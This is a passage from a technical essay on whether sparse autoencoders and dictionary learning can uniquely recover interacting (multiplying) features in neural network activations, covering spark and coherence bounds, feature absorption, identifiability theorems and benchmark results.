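and the others contain only first and second derivatives of g. If the third derivatives are linearly independent of everything else, each of these terms must vanish, and zᵢ again depends on only one learned feature.

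For larger groups, the argument is by contradiction. If the learned decoder spread one true group over two of its own groups, some linear change of features would split the true group into two parts that do not interact as required.

The independence condition for n = 2 needs a correction. As printed, it requires the rank of all the derivatives together to equal the sum of the ranks for the separate groups. A cross derivative such as c appears in the lists of both groups, so the sum counts it twice, and the two sides can be equal only if c = 0. The condition therefore excludes the products that n = 2 is meant to allow. The proof requires only that the third derivatives of different groups be independent of one another and of all first and second derivatives.

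The corrected condition restricts products less than the polynomial theorems do. Each single feature needs three dimensions for its own curve, but the products can share directions. In 768 dimensions, 200 features would use 600, and all 19,900 of their pairwise products could lie in the remaining 168. When every pair needs its own direction, the limit is 38 features, and neither case allows superposition.

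### Features that are straight but multiply

Interpretability researchers usually picture features that act linearly on their own and perhaps multiply in pairs. The theorem doesn't apply to such features for any n it covers. In the running example, c ≠ 0 rules out n = 0 and n = 1. At n = 2 each feature needs a non-zero third derivative, but for z₁ and z₂ even the second derivative is zero. The example reverses the asymmetry the theorem requires, because its most complex structure lies between the features rather than within them.

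No proof can establish unique recovery when n = 2, because the decoder may then contain the square of a single feature. Once squares are allowed, the sum and difference of z₁ and z₂ fit the data as well as the original pair. A dictionary that adds products to an SAE should therefore keep each feature's own effect linear.

We could instead put features that multiply into the same group and let the groups add, which is the case n = 1. Suppose the groups are {z₁, z₂} and {z₃, z₄}, and the only products are z₁z₂ and z₃z₄. The learned groups {z₁ + z₂, z₃ + z₄} and {z₁ − z₂, z₃ − z₄} also give an additive map, although each mixes features from both true groups. Adding a squared feature with an independent atom to each group, such as z₁² and z₃², would rule this out. So grouping helps only if some features are also curved.

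Groups may also grow too large to be useful. If "star" multiplies with "coffee" and "coffee" with "morning", all three belong to the same group. If interactions were random among thousands of features, one group would contain a sizeable share of them once the average feature had more than one partner. We could infer little about any single atom from a guarantee for that group.

### Penalising interactions in a Transformer

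Brady and colleagues also trained an autoencoder built from Transformers, whose code consists of groups called slots. The decoder computes each pixel from a weighted combination of slots. One penalty adds up the products of a pixel's weights on different slots, so it is zero when each pixel uses only one slot. A second penalty, taken from the VAE, discourages the model from using more of its code than it needs.

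The model was tested on two datasets, Sprites and CLEVR6. Sprites images show two to four objects that rarely overlap. CLEVR6 images show two to six objects that cast shadows and reflections on one another. The object score measures whether the slot with the most influence on each pixel matches the object shown there. The separation score is 100 when only one slot influences each pixel. The figures are averages over three runs.

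| Model | Sprites, object | Sprites, separation | CLEVR6, object | CLEVR6, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no penalty | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Interaction penalty only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Capacity penalty only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |
| Slot Attention, slots decoded separately | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |

The capacity penalty produced most of the improvement and sometimes reduced interactions as a side effect. Adding the interaction penalty raised separation by another 2.2 points on Sprites and 3.5 on CLEVR6. The interaction penalty alone made both CLEVR6 scores worse.

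The last row shows a standard object-learning model that decodes each slot almost independently. It separated the slots best on CLEVR6 but failed to reproduce the reflections, so a higher separation score is not always better when objects interact. The regularised Transformer reproduced the reflections, but its penalty reduces interactions of every order, so the experiment doesn't test whether the order-2 theorem describes these images.

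### Is the asymmetry plausible for text?

Brady and colleagues argue for the asymmetry only for concepts grounded in the senses, such as objects, events and attributes. The strongest case for extending it to text comes from names and fixed phrases. The words in "New York Times" combine into a meaning that none of them has alone, whereas a text's language and topic can mostly vary without affecting each other. "Star" and "coffee" would then count as parts of one concept when they form Starbucks.

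The case against such limits rests on words that modify other words. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) trained small models on SCAN, a benchmark of commands that combine actions such as "jump" and "walk" with operators such as "left" and "twice". The effect of "twice" depends entirely on the action it repeats, and neither "jump" nor "twice" has obvious parts that interact in a more complex way than the two words do with each other. Similarly, truth and negation needed a product term in the LLaMA activations that Bürger and colleagues studied, although both are simple two-valued features.

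The geometry can also depend on the training data. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, models with 64 dimensions arranged the same actions and operators differently when trained on 8% of the possible commands than when trained on 80%. Even if the asymmetry holds for word meanings, it may not hold for a network's activations. I expect it to fail more often than it holds for single features, because in the linear picture that motivates SAEs, single features have no higher-order structure of their own.

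Brady and colleagues conjecture that their proof extends to n ≥ 3, but they describe the necessary derivatives as very tedious. A higher n would allow products of three or more features but require even more curvature from each one, so the proof would still not cover SAE-like features.

Some recent work identifies concepts without limiting the order of interaction. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) uses pairs of texts and images and assumes a sparse hierarchy of causes. It aims to recover single concepts, because recovering them only as a group could leave "eyes" and "nose" mixed together. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) assumes that several levels of discrete hidden concepts shape a text. Its proof uses patterns of rank and conditional independence to find which observed variables belong to the same concept, merges the configurations that lead to the same predictions, and then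 repeats both steps one level up. This determines each concept up to a relabelling of its values. The proof uses no derivatives, so it can cover on-off concepts. However, both theorems concern the data, so a separate argument is needed to show that a network's activations contain the same concepts.

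## Sparse linear dictionaries when products enter as extra atoms

The theorems on polynomial and grouped maps exclude superposition, but results on sparse coding allow it. If only k of the r features are active at once, a dictionary with far more atoms than dimensions can still determine both the atoms and the codes. Klindt and colleagues therefore propose sparse coding for networks. They argue that training makes an activation a linear function of the features, and that compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, can then recover the features. If features multiply, the activation is linear in the features only when each product counts as a feature with its own atom.

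### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Suppose we already know the dictionary D, and the activation is x = Dz, where z is k-sparse, meaning it has at most k non-zero entries. If a different k-sparse code z′ gave the same activation, D(z − z′) would be zero. Since z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, some set of at most 2k atoms would be linearly dependent. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms, so every k-sparse code is unique exactly when the spark exceeds 2k.

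Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and k is at most d/2. In 768 dimensions, the limit on k is 384. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) prove in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* that almost every dictionary reaches this limit. Checking whether a particular dictionary does is NP-hard.

Mutual coherence is easier to compute. It is the largest overlap between two different atoms of length one:

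μ = max |dᵢ · dⱼ| over i ≠ j.

A dictionary with coherence μ has a spark of at least 1 + 1/μ, so codes with k active atoms are unique if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This guarantee is much weaker than the one based on the spark itself, k < spark/2. When 4,096 atoms share 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.0325, so coherence alone never guarantees unique codes beyond k = 15.

A large spark still allows two different codes to give nearly the same activation, which noise could then confuse. The restricted isometry property excludes this. It requires that, for some δ < 1 and every code z with at most 2k non-zero entries,

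(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

Multiplying by the dictionary then roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. Different k-sparse codes therefore give different activations, because the difference of two such codes has at most 2k non-zero entries. If δ is small enough, we can also find the code efficiently by choosing the one with the smallest L1 norm among those that give the observed activations. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) reviews the result that random dictionaries allow such recovery once d ≥ C k log(r/k), where C is a constant.

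An SAE doesn't solve an optimisation problem for each activation, so it may miss a code even when that code is unique. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that reads back every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in k, whereas sparse optimisation needs a width linear in k, up to a logarithm. An SAE's encoder applies one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the shared encoder's errors as a separate obstacle to recovering features.

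### Learning the dictionary from data

Hillar and Sommer prove that the data can determine an unknown dictionary as well as the codes. Suppose the true dictionary has r atoms and a spark above 2k, and the data are generated from k + 1 randomly drawn codes for each possible set of k active atoms. Then, with probability one, any other dictionary of r atoms that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes has the same atoms and codes, up to order and scale. The other dictionary doesn't have to satisfy the spark condition.

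The theorem has a simple proof if we assume more samples. Samples that share the same k active atoms span a k-dimensional subspace. Any other dictionary that fits the data has only finitely many sets of k atoms, so with enough samples, k of these samples must also share a set in that dictionary, and that set must span the same subspace. We can therefore match subspaces between the two dictionaries. Two subspaces that share one atom intersect only along that atom, so their intersection isolates it.

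The theorem requires an unrealistic number of samples. For 4,096 atoms and k = 32, that number is 33 for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ possible sets of 32 atoms.

Garfinkle and Hillar show that far fewer sets are enough if all the chosen sets have the same size, each atom belongs to equally many of them, and each atom is the only one common to all the chosen sets that contain it. For example, suppose 4,096 atoms are arranged in a 64 × 64 grid, and every row and every column is a set of active atoms. Each atom is the only one shared by its row and its column, so 128 sets suffice for k = 64.

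The proof still uses an enormous number of samples per set, because it allows for a rival dictionary that uses every possible set of its atoms. Simulations with small dictionaries succeeded with a small fraction of that number. The theorem also shows that if the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms grows at most in proportion to it.

The codes in each set must vary enough that any k of them are linearly independent. On-off features fail this condition for every k above one, because the activation is the same whenever the same features are on. The activations for a given combination of active features are therefore a single point and don't span the whole subspace.

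Extra atoms in the learned dictionary weaken the guarantee. If each true atom belongs to q of the chosen sets, every extra atom reduces the number of true atoms guaranteed by the theorem by up to q − 1. In the grid q is 2, so each extra atom reduces it by at most one. With another standard design, in which the sets are runs of 32 neighbouring atoms on a circle, 133 extra atoms are enough to remove the guarantee for all 4,096 true atoms. Researchers don't know how many features a language model has, so they can't match the size of the dictionary to it. These conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so a dictionary that violates them may still be correct.

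### The cost of product atoms

If every pair of active features interacts and every product has its own atom, the code for k active features has k(k + 1)/2 non-zero entries. For k = 40 that is 820, so in 768 dimensions the active atoms alone are linearly dependent.

The spark must exceed twice the number of active atoms, so unique codes require k(k + 1) ≤ 768, which limits k to 27. The earlier limit of 38 applied to one set of active features at a time. Here, two codes with different active features must also give different activations.

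| Guarantee of unique codes, d = 768 and 4,096 features | Largest k without products | Largest k if all pairs interact |
|---|---|---|
| Spark, for the best possible dictionary | 384 | 27 |
| Mutual coherence, for the best possible dictionary | 15 | 4 |

Products also make the condition for efficient recovery with random dictionaries harder to meet. They increase the number of atoms from 4,096 to about 8.4 million and, for k = 32, the number of active atoms from 32 to 528. The quantity k log(r/k) therefore grows from about 155 to about 5,100, while the number of dimensions stays at 768.

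These are worst cases in two respects. First, few pairs may interact in practice. If a tenth of the 780 pairs among 40 active features interacted, 118 atoms would be active, and unique codes would need only 236 dimensions.

Second, the count treats the strength of each product atom as a free number, although z₁ and z₂ already determine z₁z₂. For a fixed set of k active features, the activations fill a curved surface of k dimensions rather than a flat space of k(k + 1)/2 dimensions. Two such surfaces in general position don't meet if 2k < d. A method that enforced the product relations, which an ordinary SAE doesn't, might therefore bring the limit back close to 384, though this dimension count doesn't prove it.

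### A product atom never appears without its parents

A second problem remains even with enough dimensions. The atom c for z₁z₂ is active only when a and b are both active, so every set of active atoms that contains c also contains a and b, however many tokens we collect. This violates the condition that each atom be the only one common to all the sets that contain it.

The failure is more than a gap in the proof. For any numbers λ and μ,

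x = a (z₁ − λz₁z₂) + b (z₂ − μz₁z₂) + (c + λa + μb) z₁z₂.

This is another three-atom description of the running example. It reproduces every activation exactly and, apart from occasional cancellations, uses the same number of active atoms. The data can determine the directions of a and b, provided each feature also appears without the other, but they determine c only up to adding multiples of a and b.

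The polynomial theorems determine the direction of c, but leave a and b dependent on the features' zero points. Sparsity fixes the zero points but leaves c ambiguous, because it doesn't require the third code entry to equal the product of the other two. Adding this constraint would make λ and μ zero.

Among these descriptions, an L1 penalty tends to favor the wrong one. As in the worked example, moving part of a and b into the product atom never increases the penalty, as long as the code entries stay non-negative. For on-off features, λ = μ = 1 gives the merged atom a + b + c.

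### Feature absorption

The same thing happens to any feature that appears only together with another, even when nothing multiplies. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *A is for Absorption* with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was on 25% of the time and each of the others 5%, and the activation was the sum of the active directions. An SAE with four atoms and an L1 penalty recovered all four features when they were independent.

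The researchers then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was on, without changing how often feature 1 occurred. The atom for feature 1 became the sum of both directions, and the atom for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was on. They call this "feature absorption". The two independent features were unaffected.

Their proof uses a family of solutions with a parameter δ, which is λ in the formula above under another name. The child's atom is f₁ + δf₀, and the parent's code drops from 1 to 1 − δ when both are on. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the expected L1 penalty is

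p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are on and p₁₀ the probability that only the parent is. In the toy data, full absorption reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets the child's atom grow longer. If every atom has length one, as in many SAEs, the penalty falls only to 0.27, but full absorption still has the lowest value.

Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied slightly, its atom responded at 0.22 instead of 1.00 in the presence of the child, and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When the child occurred without the parent in 5% of cases, the parent's atom responded at 0.67. Slight noise in a product atom's activity therefore doesn't rule out absorption.

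Chanin and colleagues tested language models on a property with known answers, the first letter of a word. In one SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, an atom seemed to mean "starts with S" but didn't respond to "short". An atom specific to that word responded instead. Its overlap with the direction of a supervised "starts with S" probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main atom's, but it was about five times as active. Deleting this atom greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After the team removed the probe's direction from the atom, deleting the atom had no significant effect, so the earlier effect came from the absorbed part.

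They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main atom is completely inactive and one other atom dominates. An inactive atom is therefore weak evidence that its feature is absent.

### Merged pairs in a toy model

An SAE can merge features even when they aren't nested. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) used four features, which we can picture as two colours and two shapes. Every input had one colour and one shape, each with a strength between 0 and 1. A small network stored the features in two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on these activations learned atoms for colour–shape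 combinations, whatever the learning rate or the size of the L1 penalty.

Finding the combinations was arguably right when the two strengths were always equal, because the activations then lay exactly on the diagonals. But the SAEs found the combinations even more cleanly when the strengths were independent, because of the penalty. Atoms along the axes and atoms along the diagonals both reconstruct the activations exactly, but if the strengths s and t are independent and uniform, the expected penalty is E(s + t) = 1 for the axes and √2 E(max(s, t)) ≈ 0.94 for the diagonals.

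In a further test, 75% of the inputs had only one feature. By the same calculation, the expected penalty is 0.63 for the true atoms and 0.77 for the diagonals. The true atoms should have the lower penalty once about 22% of the inputs have a single feature. More SAEs did find them in this test, but no setting worked consistently, so training still often misses the right answer when the objective favours it over the diagonals.

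Anders and colleagues also tried penalising similarity between atoms. This didn't help, because the diagonals are as far apart as the axes. One version also made some atoms collapse onto each other. They expect larger sets of features to cause less trouble, because 100 colours and 100 shapes make 10,000 combinations, each much rarer than the colour or shape in it.

### When the best SAE matches the true features

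The classical theorems concern any dictionary that fits the data, while recent work studies which solutions minimise the SAE's training objective. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an SAE whose encoder and decoder share the same weights. They assume that the features are non-negative and independent, that each is zero with probability S, and that the activation is their weighted sum.

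The true features provably minimise the reconstruction error as the sparsity S approaches 1, provided no two feature directions have a positive overlap. If the dictionary also has exactly as many atoms as features, this solution is unique. In the limit, almost every non-zero activation contains a single feature, so products almost never occur.

At lower sparsity, features can shrink or vanish. In one example, three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two dimensions, and the last two point in opposite directions. The SAE's code for them is 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first.

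No method could do better on that example, because the activation contains only the difference between the two opposite features. Two opposite atoms are linearly dependent, so their spark is 2. Any larger group of atoms in a plane has a spark of at most 3. The theory takes these arrangements from toy models. Thousands of atoms in general position in 768 dimensions have a much larger spark, so the need for extreme sparsity may come largely from the assumed geometry.

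The condition on overlaps is also restrictive. At most 2d non-zero vectors in d dimensions can avoid positive overlaps with one another, so 768 dimensions allow at most 1,536 features. The paper's synthetic experiment has 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40. The predicted trend still appeared, with fewer features activating the same atom as the features became sparser.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, drop the shared weights and cover several related methods. They replace the reconstruction error with a simpler sum, which counts only activations with a single active feature. The replacement requires each of the r features to be active with probability at most 1/r, or at most one active feature on average. The difference from the true error is then at most

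r² C (1 − S)²,

where C is the largest squared error on any input. At the permitted limit, 1 − S = 1/r, this bound equals C and gives no useful information. It becomes informative only for much sparser features, such as ones ten times rarer, where it is C/100. Products drop out of the simplified sum altogether, since they are zero when only one feature is active.

The simplified problem is piecewise biconvex. As long as the same features activate the same atoms, the error is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and in the encoder when the decoder is fixed. But the error isn't convex in both together, and two kinds of wrong solution are possible.

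In the first kind, reconstruction is perfect but the atoms are wrong. Suppose two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), never occur together, and the dictionary has three unit-length atoms along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each feature is the sum of two of these atoms with equal weights, so a ReLU encoder, which sets negative scores to zero, reconstructs both features exactly. Allowing only one active atom would rule this out, by the k = 1 case of Hillar and Sommer's theorem. The ambiguity therefore comes from allowing more active atoms than active features, which is hard to avoid when researchers don't know k.

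In the second kind, training stops early. Tang and colleagues give an example with the same two features and two atoms. One atom responds to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the other never responds. The error is large, but changing the encoder or the decoder alone can't reduce it without altering which features activate which atoms. They prove that if an encoder can divide the features among the atoms so that some atom gets at least two, then that division has a point like this. Real training changes the encoder and decoder together, so it won't necessarily get stuck at every such point.

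The theory also shows that absorption is possible when concepts are nested. If one atom can respond to all breeds of dog, an encoder can also split off at least one breed into an atom of its own. Chanin and colleagues make a stronger argument by showing that absorption lowers the L1 penalty.

### Benchmarks and remedies

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. Each feature was active 1% of the time, so about ten were active at once, ten times as many as their theory permits. They trained SAEs with 16,000 atoms and counted a feature as recovered if some atom's encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. They then tried a remedy called feature anchoring, which pulls some atoms towards known feature directions, and scored only the features that had not been anchored.

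| SAE | Recovered | Recovered with anchoring | Average best match | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| BatchTopK (k averaged over a batch) | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 | 0.988 |

The TopK results are encouraging because none of the theory covers the data they come from. However, the features in that data only add, and 1,000 features in 768 dimensions is mild superposition. The scores in the first two rows are barely better than the average best match of about 0.15 that 16,000 random directions would give, which suggests poorly tuned training more than a basic limit of these two methods.

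Anchoring helped by only a few percentage points here. On image representations from the model CLIP, it raised recovery from 0% to 24%, but the anchors and the reference directions were both average activations of image classes, so part of the gain may come from pulling atoms towards whatever the class averages have in common. Anchoring also requires knowing some features in advance.

A second remedy is to restart atoms that never respond. On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the final training loss, which is consistent with escaping a bad solution, but the experiment didn't measure whether the atoms became more accurate.

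Cui and colleagues propose giving activation coordinates that mix many features less weight in the reconstruction error. On synthetic data with low sparsity, this brought the codes closer to the true features. On Pythia-160M, it raised an automatic interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average. That score measures how well a language model's description of an atom predicts when the atom responds. A merged atom such as "Starbucks" could also score highly, so the increase is weak evidence that the method recovers the true features.

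The choice of k matters more than most of these remedies. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 features, in which the number of active features varied between inputs. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with k = 20 but 23.4% with k = 50. A method that controls how often each atom responds recovered all the features when its target frequencies covered the true ones, and 3.9% when they didn't.

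Product atoms would make both settings harder to choose. If every pair interacts, an input with five active features needs 15 atoms and an input with ten needs 55, so no single k suits both inputs. The atoms' frequencies would also vary more, since two independent features that are each active on 1% of tokens have a product that is active on only 0.01%.

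## Whether trained networks hold features that add or features that multiply

Sparse coding can recover features that a network stores as a sum, but it doesn't explain why a trained network would store them that way. Features such as "this text is in French" are first properties of the world. They produce a text or picture in some complicated way, and the network turns that input into an activation. The mixing map g covers both steps. To recover the features, the network has to undo the way they produced the input, so that g becomes simple, and the dictionary then has to invert g.

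Even a perfect dictionary cannot correct a failure of the first inversion. It cannot recover a feature that the network has discarded. If the network stores a z₁ + b (z₁ XOR z₂), an additive dictionary will find z₁ and z₁ XOR z₂, even if z₂ is the feature that matters in the world.

### Two models with the same outputs

The training objective settles part of the first inversion. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that compute probabilities in the way Liu and colleagues describe, from the last-layer activation x and an output vector w_y for each label y. The labels are next tokens in a language model and classes in an ordinary classifier. Suppose a second model of the same width, with activations x′ and output vectors w′, gives the same probabilities for every input. The log ratio of any two labels' probabilities is then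 the same in both models, so

(w_y − w_y₀)·x = (w′_y − w′_y₀)·x′.

With d such pairs of labels, the equations become Lᵀx = L′ᵀx′, where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between output vectors. If both matrices are invertible, x′ = Mx for a single invertible matrix M. The requirement that both be invertible is called the diversity condition, and a language model's vocabulary easily satisfies it. Liu and colleagues rely on essentially the same condition, as does *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025).

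An invertible linear map M cannot create or remove an interaction. If x = a z₁ + b z₂ + c z₁z₂ in the first model, the coefficient of z₁z₂ in the second is Mc, which is zero only if c is zero. For two given on-off features, the output probabilities therefore determine whether the features add in the last layer. For the log odds of a token y against y₀, the value with both features on, minus the two values with only one on, plus the value with neither on, equals (w_y − w_y₀)·c. If "star" and "coffee" together raise the log odds of "bucks" by more than the sum of their separate effects, c cannot be zero. But the outputs don't determine which pair of features to use, so the choice between "true" and its XOR with "negated" remains open.

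Roeder and colleagues compared four public GPT-2 models on about 2,000 sentences, measuring how well their activations correlated after the best linear alignment. The last layers matched much better than three earlier layers, which is consistent with the theory. However, the four models have different widths, a case the original theorem doesn't cover.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed both the equal-width requirement and the diversity condition. It proved that two next-token predictors give the same probabilities exactly when the parts of their activations and output vectors that affect the probabilities are linearly related. The rest of the activation can be distorted in any way. In the paper's illustration, four activations form a parallelogram in one model but not in another with identical outputs. The points 0, a, b and a + b form a parallelogram, so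 one model can store two features additively while the other doesn't. A linear probe for whether a text is in English works in both.

### Almost the same outputs

Trained models never exactly match the true distribution of text. Marconato and colleagues point out that a model of limited width may be unable to express that distribution, and that it gives every sequence some probability even though some sequences never occur in real text.

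Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have nearly the same outputs but very different activations. In their construction, every activation points roughly towards the output vector of its most likely label. A second model rearranges the output vectors and moves each cluster of activations along with its label. As the output vectors get longer, both models assign probabilities close to 1 to the same labels, so their outputs converge while the clusters stay in different places. When the researchers raised the length from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the activations after linear alignment stayed at or below 0.001.

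Image classifiers with two-dimensional activations showed a similar rearrangement. In one training run, the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The two models had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their outputs differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Two dimensions force clusters into an order around a circle, a constraint that wider networks don't have.

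Closeness does imply similar activations when it is measured with a stricter distance, which gives the log probability of an unlikely label as much weight as that of a likely one. If this distance is ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the activations is at most 2dε. For d = 768, this bound is informative only when ε is below 1/1,536. In simulations, wider networks were closer to one another by both measures.

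The likelihood loss gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If only the output vectors of such tokens have a component along the direction c, two well-trained models could differ in whether the features interact.

### Earlier layers

Most SAEs are trained on middle layers, which none of these theorems covers. Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to middle layers by assuming that the later layers roughly preserve distances. If those later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, and the network's outputs are identifiable, two training runs give the same middle-layer activations up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). That square root grows quickly, from 0.14 at L = 0.01 to 0.46 at L = 0.1.

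A layer that computes products violates the assumption. Suppose one layer stores a z₁ + b z₂ and the next adds c z₁z₂, where a, b and c are perpendicular unit vectors. Each unit increase in z₁ moves the first layer's activation by a and the second's by a + c z₂. When z₂ = 1, the second movement is 41% longer than the first. The guarantee is therefore weakest when later layers create strong interactions.

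### Enough dimensions, or too few

Agreement between two models doesn't show that either recovered the features of the world. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt bring in the true features by assuming that they determine the labels through

p(y | z) = softmax(Wz).

The effective dimension is the rank of W after subtracting its average row from every row. This is the number of independent combinations of features that the labels depend on. The network takes an invertible nonlinear function of z as input, turns it into d numbers and predicts the label from them with a linear readout U.

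If d is at least the effective dimension, every network that reaches the lowest possible loss has

x = Az + ν(z),  UA = W,

where ν(z) lies in directions that the readout ignores. The proof resembles the one by Roeder and colleagues, with the true features in place of a second model. A network with enough dimensions can match the true probabilities exactly, so every optimal network must do so, and the log ratios then force the linear relation. Products can still appear in ν(z), where they have no effect on the output.

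This result depends heavily on the assumption about W. If the log odds also depend on z₁z₂, we have to include the product in z as a feature of its own. The theorem then gives the product a direction c, with Uc equal to the product's column in W. That column is not zero, so c is not zero either. A network with enough dimensions is linear in whatever quantities make the log odds linear, and those may include products.

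If d is smaller than the effective dimension and the features fill an open region, the best encoder is generically nonlinear. The proof is by contradiction. With too few dimensions, a linear encoder maps some non-zero combinations of features to zero, and for those the network gives every label equal probability. Unless W has a special structure, such an encoder can be optimal only if every label has the same output vector. But then the network would give every label equal probability for every input, and even a weak linear encoder does better than that.

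The theorem proves nonlinearity, which need not mean multiplication, but a small example shows how an interaction can arise. Let each label consist of two signs, y₁ and y₂, with log probability y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ plus a normalising term. The effective dimension is two. Give the network one dimension and fix the output numbers at y₁ + y₂. The best activation for each input is then

x = artanh((tanh z₁ + tanh z₂)/2).

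Raising z₁ from 0 to 2 increases x by 0.53 when z₂ is 0 and by 1.47 when z₂ is 2. The true log odds contain no product, so this interaction comes entirely from the shortage of dimensions.

The network could also drop z₂ and store x = z₁, which is linear. If the two features are independent and have the same symmetric distribution, dropping one never gives a higher loss than having both share the dimension. The word "generically" in the theorem excludes cases like this one, where the two halves of the label are independent. A shortage of dimensions can therefore lead a network either to mix features nonlinearly or to drop some.

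Zhou and Klindt tested the threshold with 64 labels and an effective dimension of eight. They trained linear encoders and small neural networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 output dimensions, using three feature distributions and ten random seeds. Below eight dimensions, the neural networks always matched the true probabilities better than the linear encoders did. At eight and ten dimensions, both came close to a perfect match. The experiment confirms that nonlinear encoding helps below the threshold, but it didn't measure whether the features multiplied. Both kinds of encoder also received the features directly, so neither had to invert a complicated input.

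How this applies to language models depends on the layer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the effective dimension could be as high as 49,999, while GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. If ordinary text requires more than 768 dimensions, some interactions in the last layer may reflect the size of the model and weaken in wider ones. The same argument doesn't apply to a middle layer, because the theorem assumes a linear readout and later layers are nonlinear. Those later layers can filter out interference, as the decoder of Shi and colleagues did when it recovered two rare features from their difference. Exactly sparse features also don't fill an open region when k is smaller than r, so superposition alone doesn't imply that features interact.

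### Two routes to single features

Even with enough dimensions, A can mix the features. Zhou and Klindt remove this mixing in two ways.

The first way requires non-negative features and activations, and as many neurons as features. Within each label, the features are independent and exponentially distributed, with rates that depend on the label and meet some further conditions. Among the networks with the lowest loss and a fixed amount of variation within each label, training is supposed to reach the one with the smallest average ‖x‖². If one neuron combines two features with positive weights, their product adds a positive term to this average. The network with the smallest average therefore gives every neuron exactly one feature.

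In simulations with five features and 100 labels, the networks had to undo a nonlinear mixing. All ten runs with a weight decay of 0.03, which penalises large weights, reached a correlation of 0.90 with the individual features within a million updates, compared with three of ten runs without weight decay. A network with an unrestricted linear output also reached 0.968 at that setting, so non-negative activations were less important in practice than in the proof. The signs of the features mattered much more, since flipping each sign with probability 0.1 lowered the correlation from 0.994 to 0.77, and random signs lowered it to 0.05.

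The second way allows more features than dimensions. It assumes that the labels depend on z only through a compressed version A*z, that at most k features are active, and that the spark of A* exceeds 2k. The learned A then maps the same combinations of features to zero as A* does, so it has the same spark and every k-sparse z has a unique code. In this account, superposition comes from the task, which requires only A*z, and the network has enough dimensions to represent A*z.

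The test used 16 features in eight dimensions, with one to three active at once. Given the learned A, sparse decoding recovered the features almost perfectly, while an ordinary linear readout explained about half of their variance. Dictionary learning, which also had to find the atoms, reached a correlation of about 0.86 with one active feature and did notably worse with more. The encoder was linear by design, so the first inversion could not fail, and the remaining errors came from the second.

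Zhou and Klindt also looked for indirect evidence in trained models and macaque neurons. If networks recover the same true features, neurons that are easier to interpret in one network should have closer matches in another. This relation was positive for all 12 ordered pairs of four vision models, and weaker but positive among GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama. Recordings from 58 neurons in one macaque and 110 in another gave correlations of 0.158 and 0.135, neither statistically significant (p = 0.099 and 0.31).

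These comparisons test agreement between systems more than linearity. The language models received single words as input, so features that usually come from different words, such as "star" and "coffee", were unlikely to combine.

### Measuring interactions

The truth and negation experiments measured an interaction directly, by comparing activations in all four states. Questions about a text offer another case. Marconato and colleagues analyse relational linearity, in which the activation after a context s and a query q is

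x(s, q) = A_q x(s) + a_q,

at least in the directions that matter for the answer. The context might be "Rome" and the query "is the capital of". If only the vector a_q changed with the query, context and query would add. If the matrix A_q changes too, the effect of each feature of "Rome" depends on the query, which is an interaction in the activation itself. Marconato and colleagues cite evidence from Hernandez and colleagues that hidden layers of language models have this property.

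Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, searched for products without choosing the features in advance. Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 atoms on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's errors from its code ẑ. The second model has a linear part and a part built from

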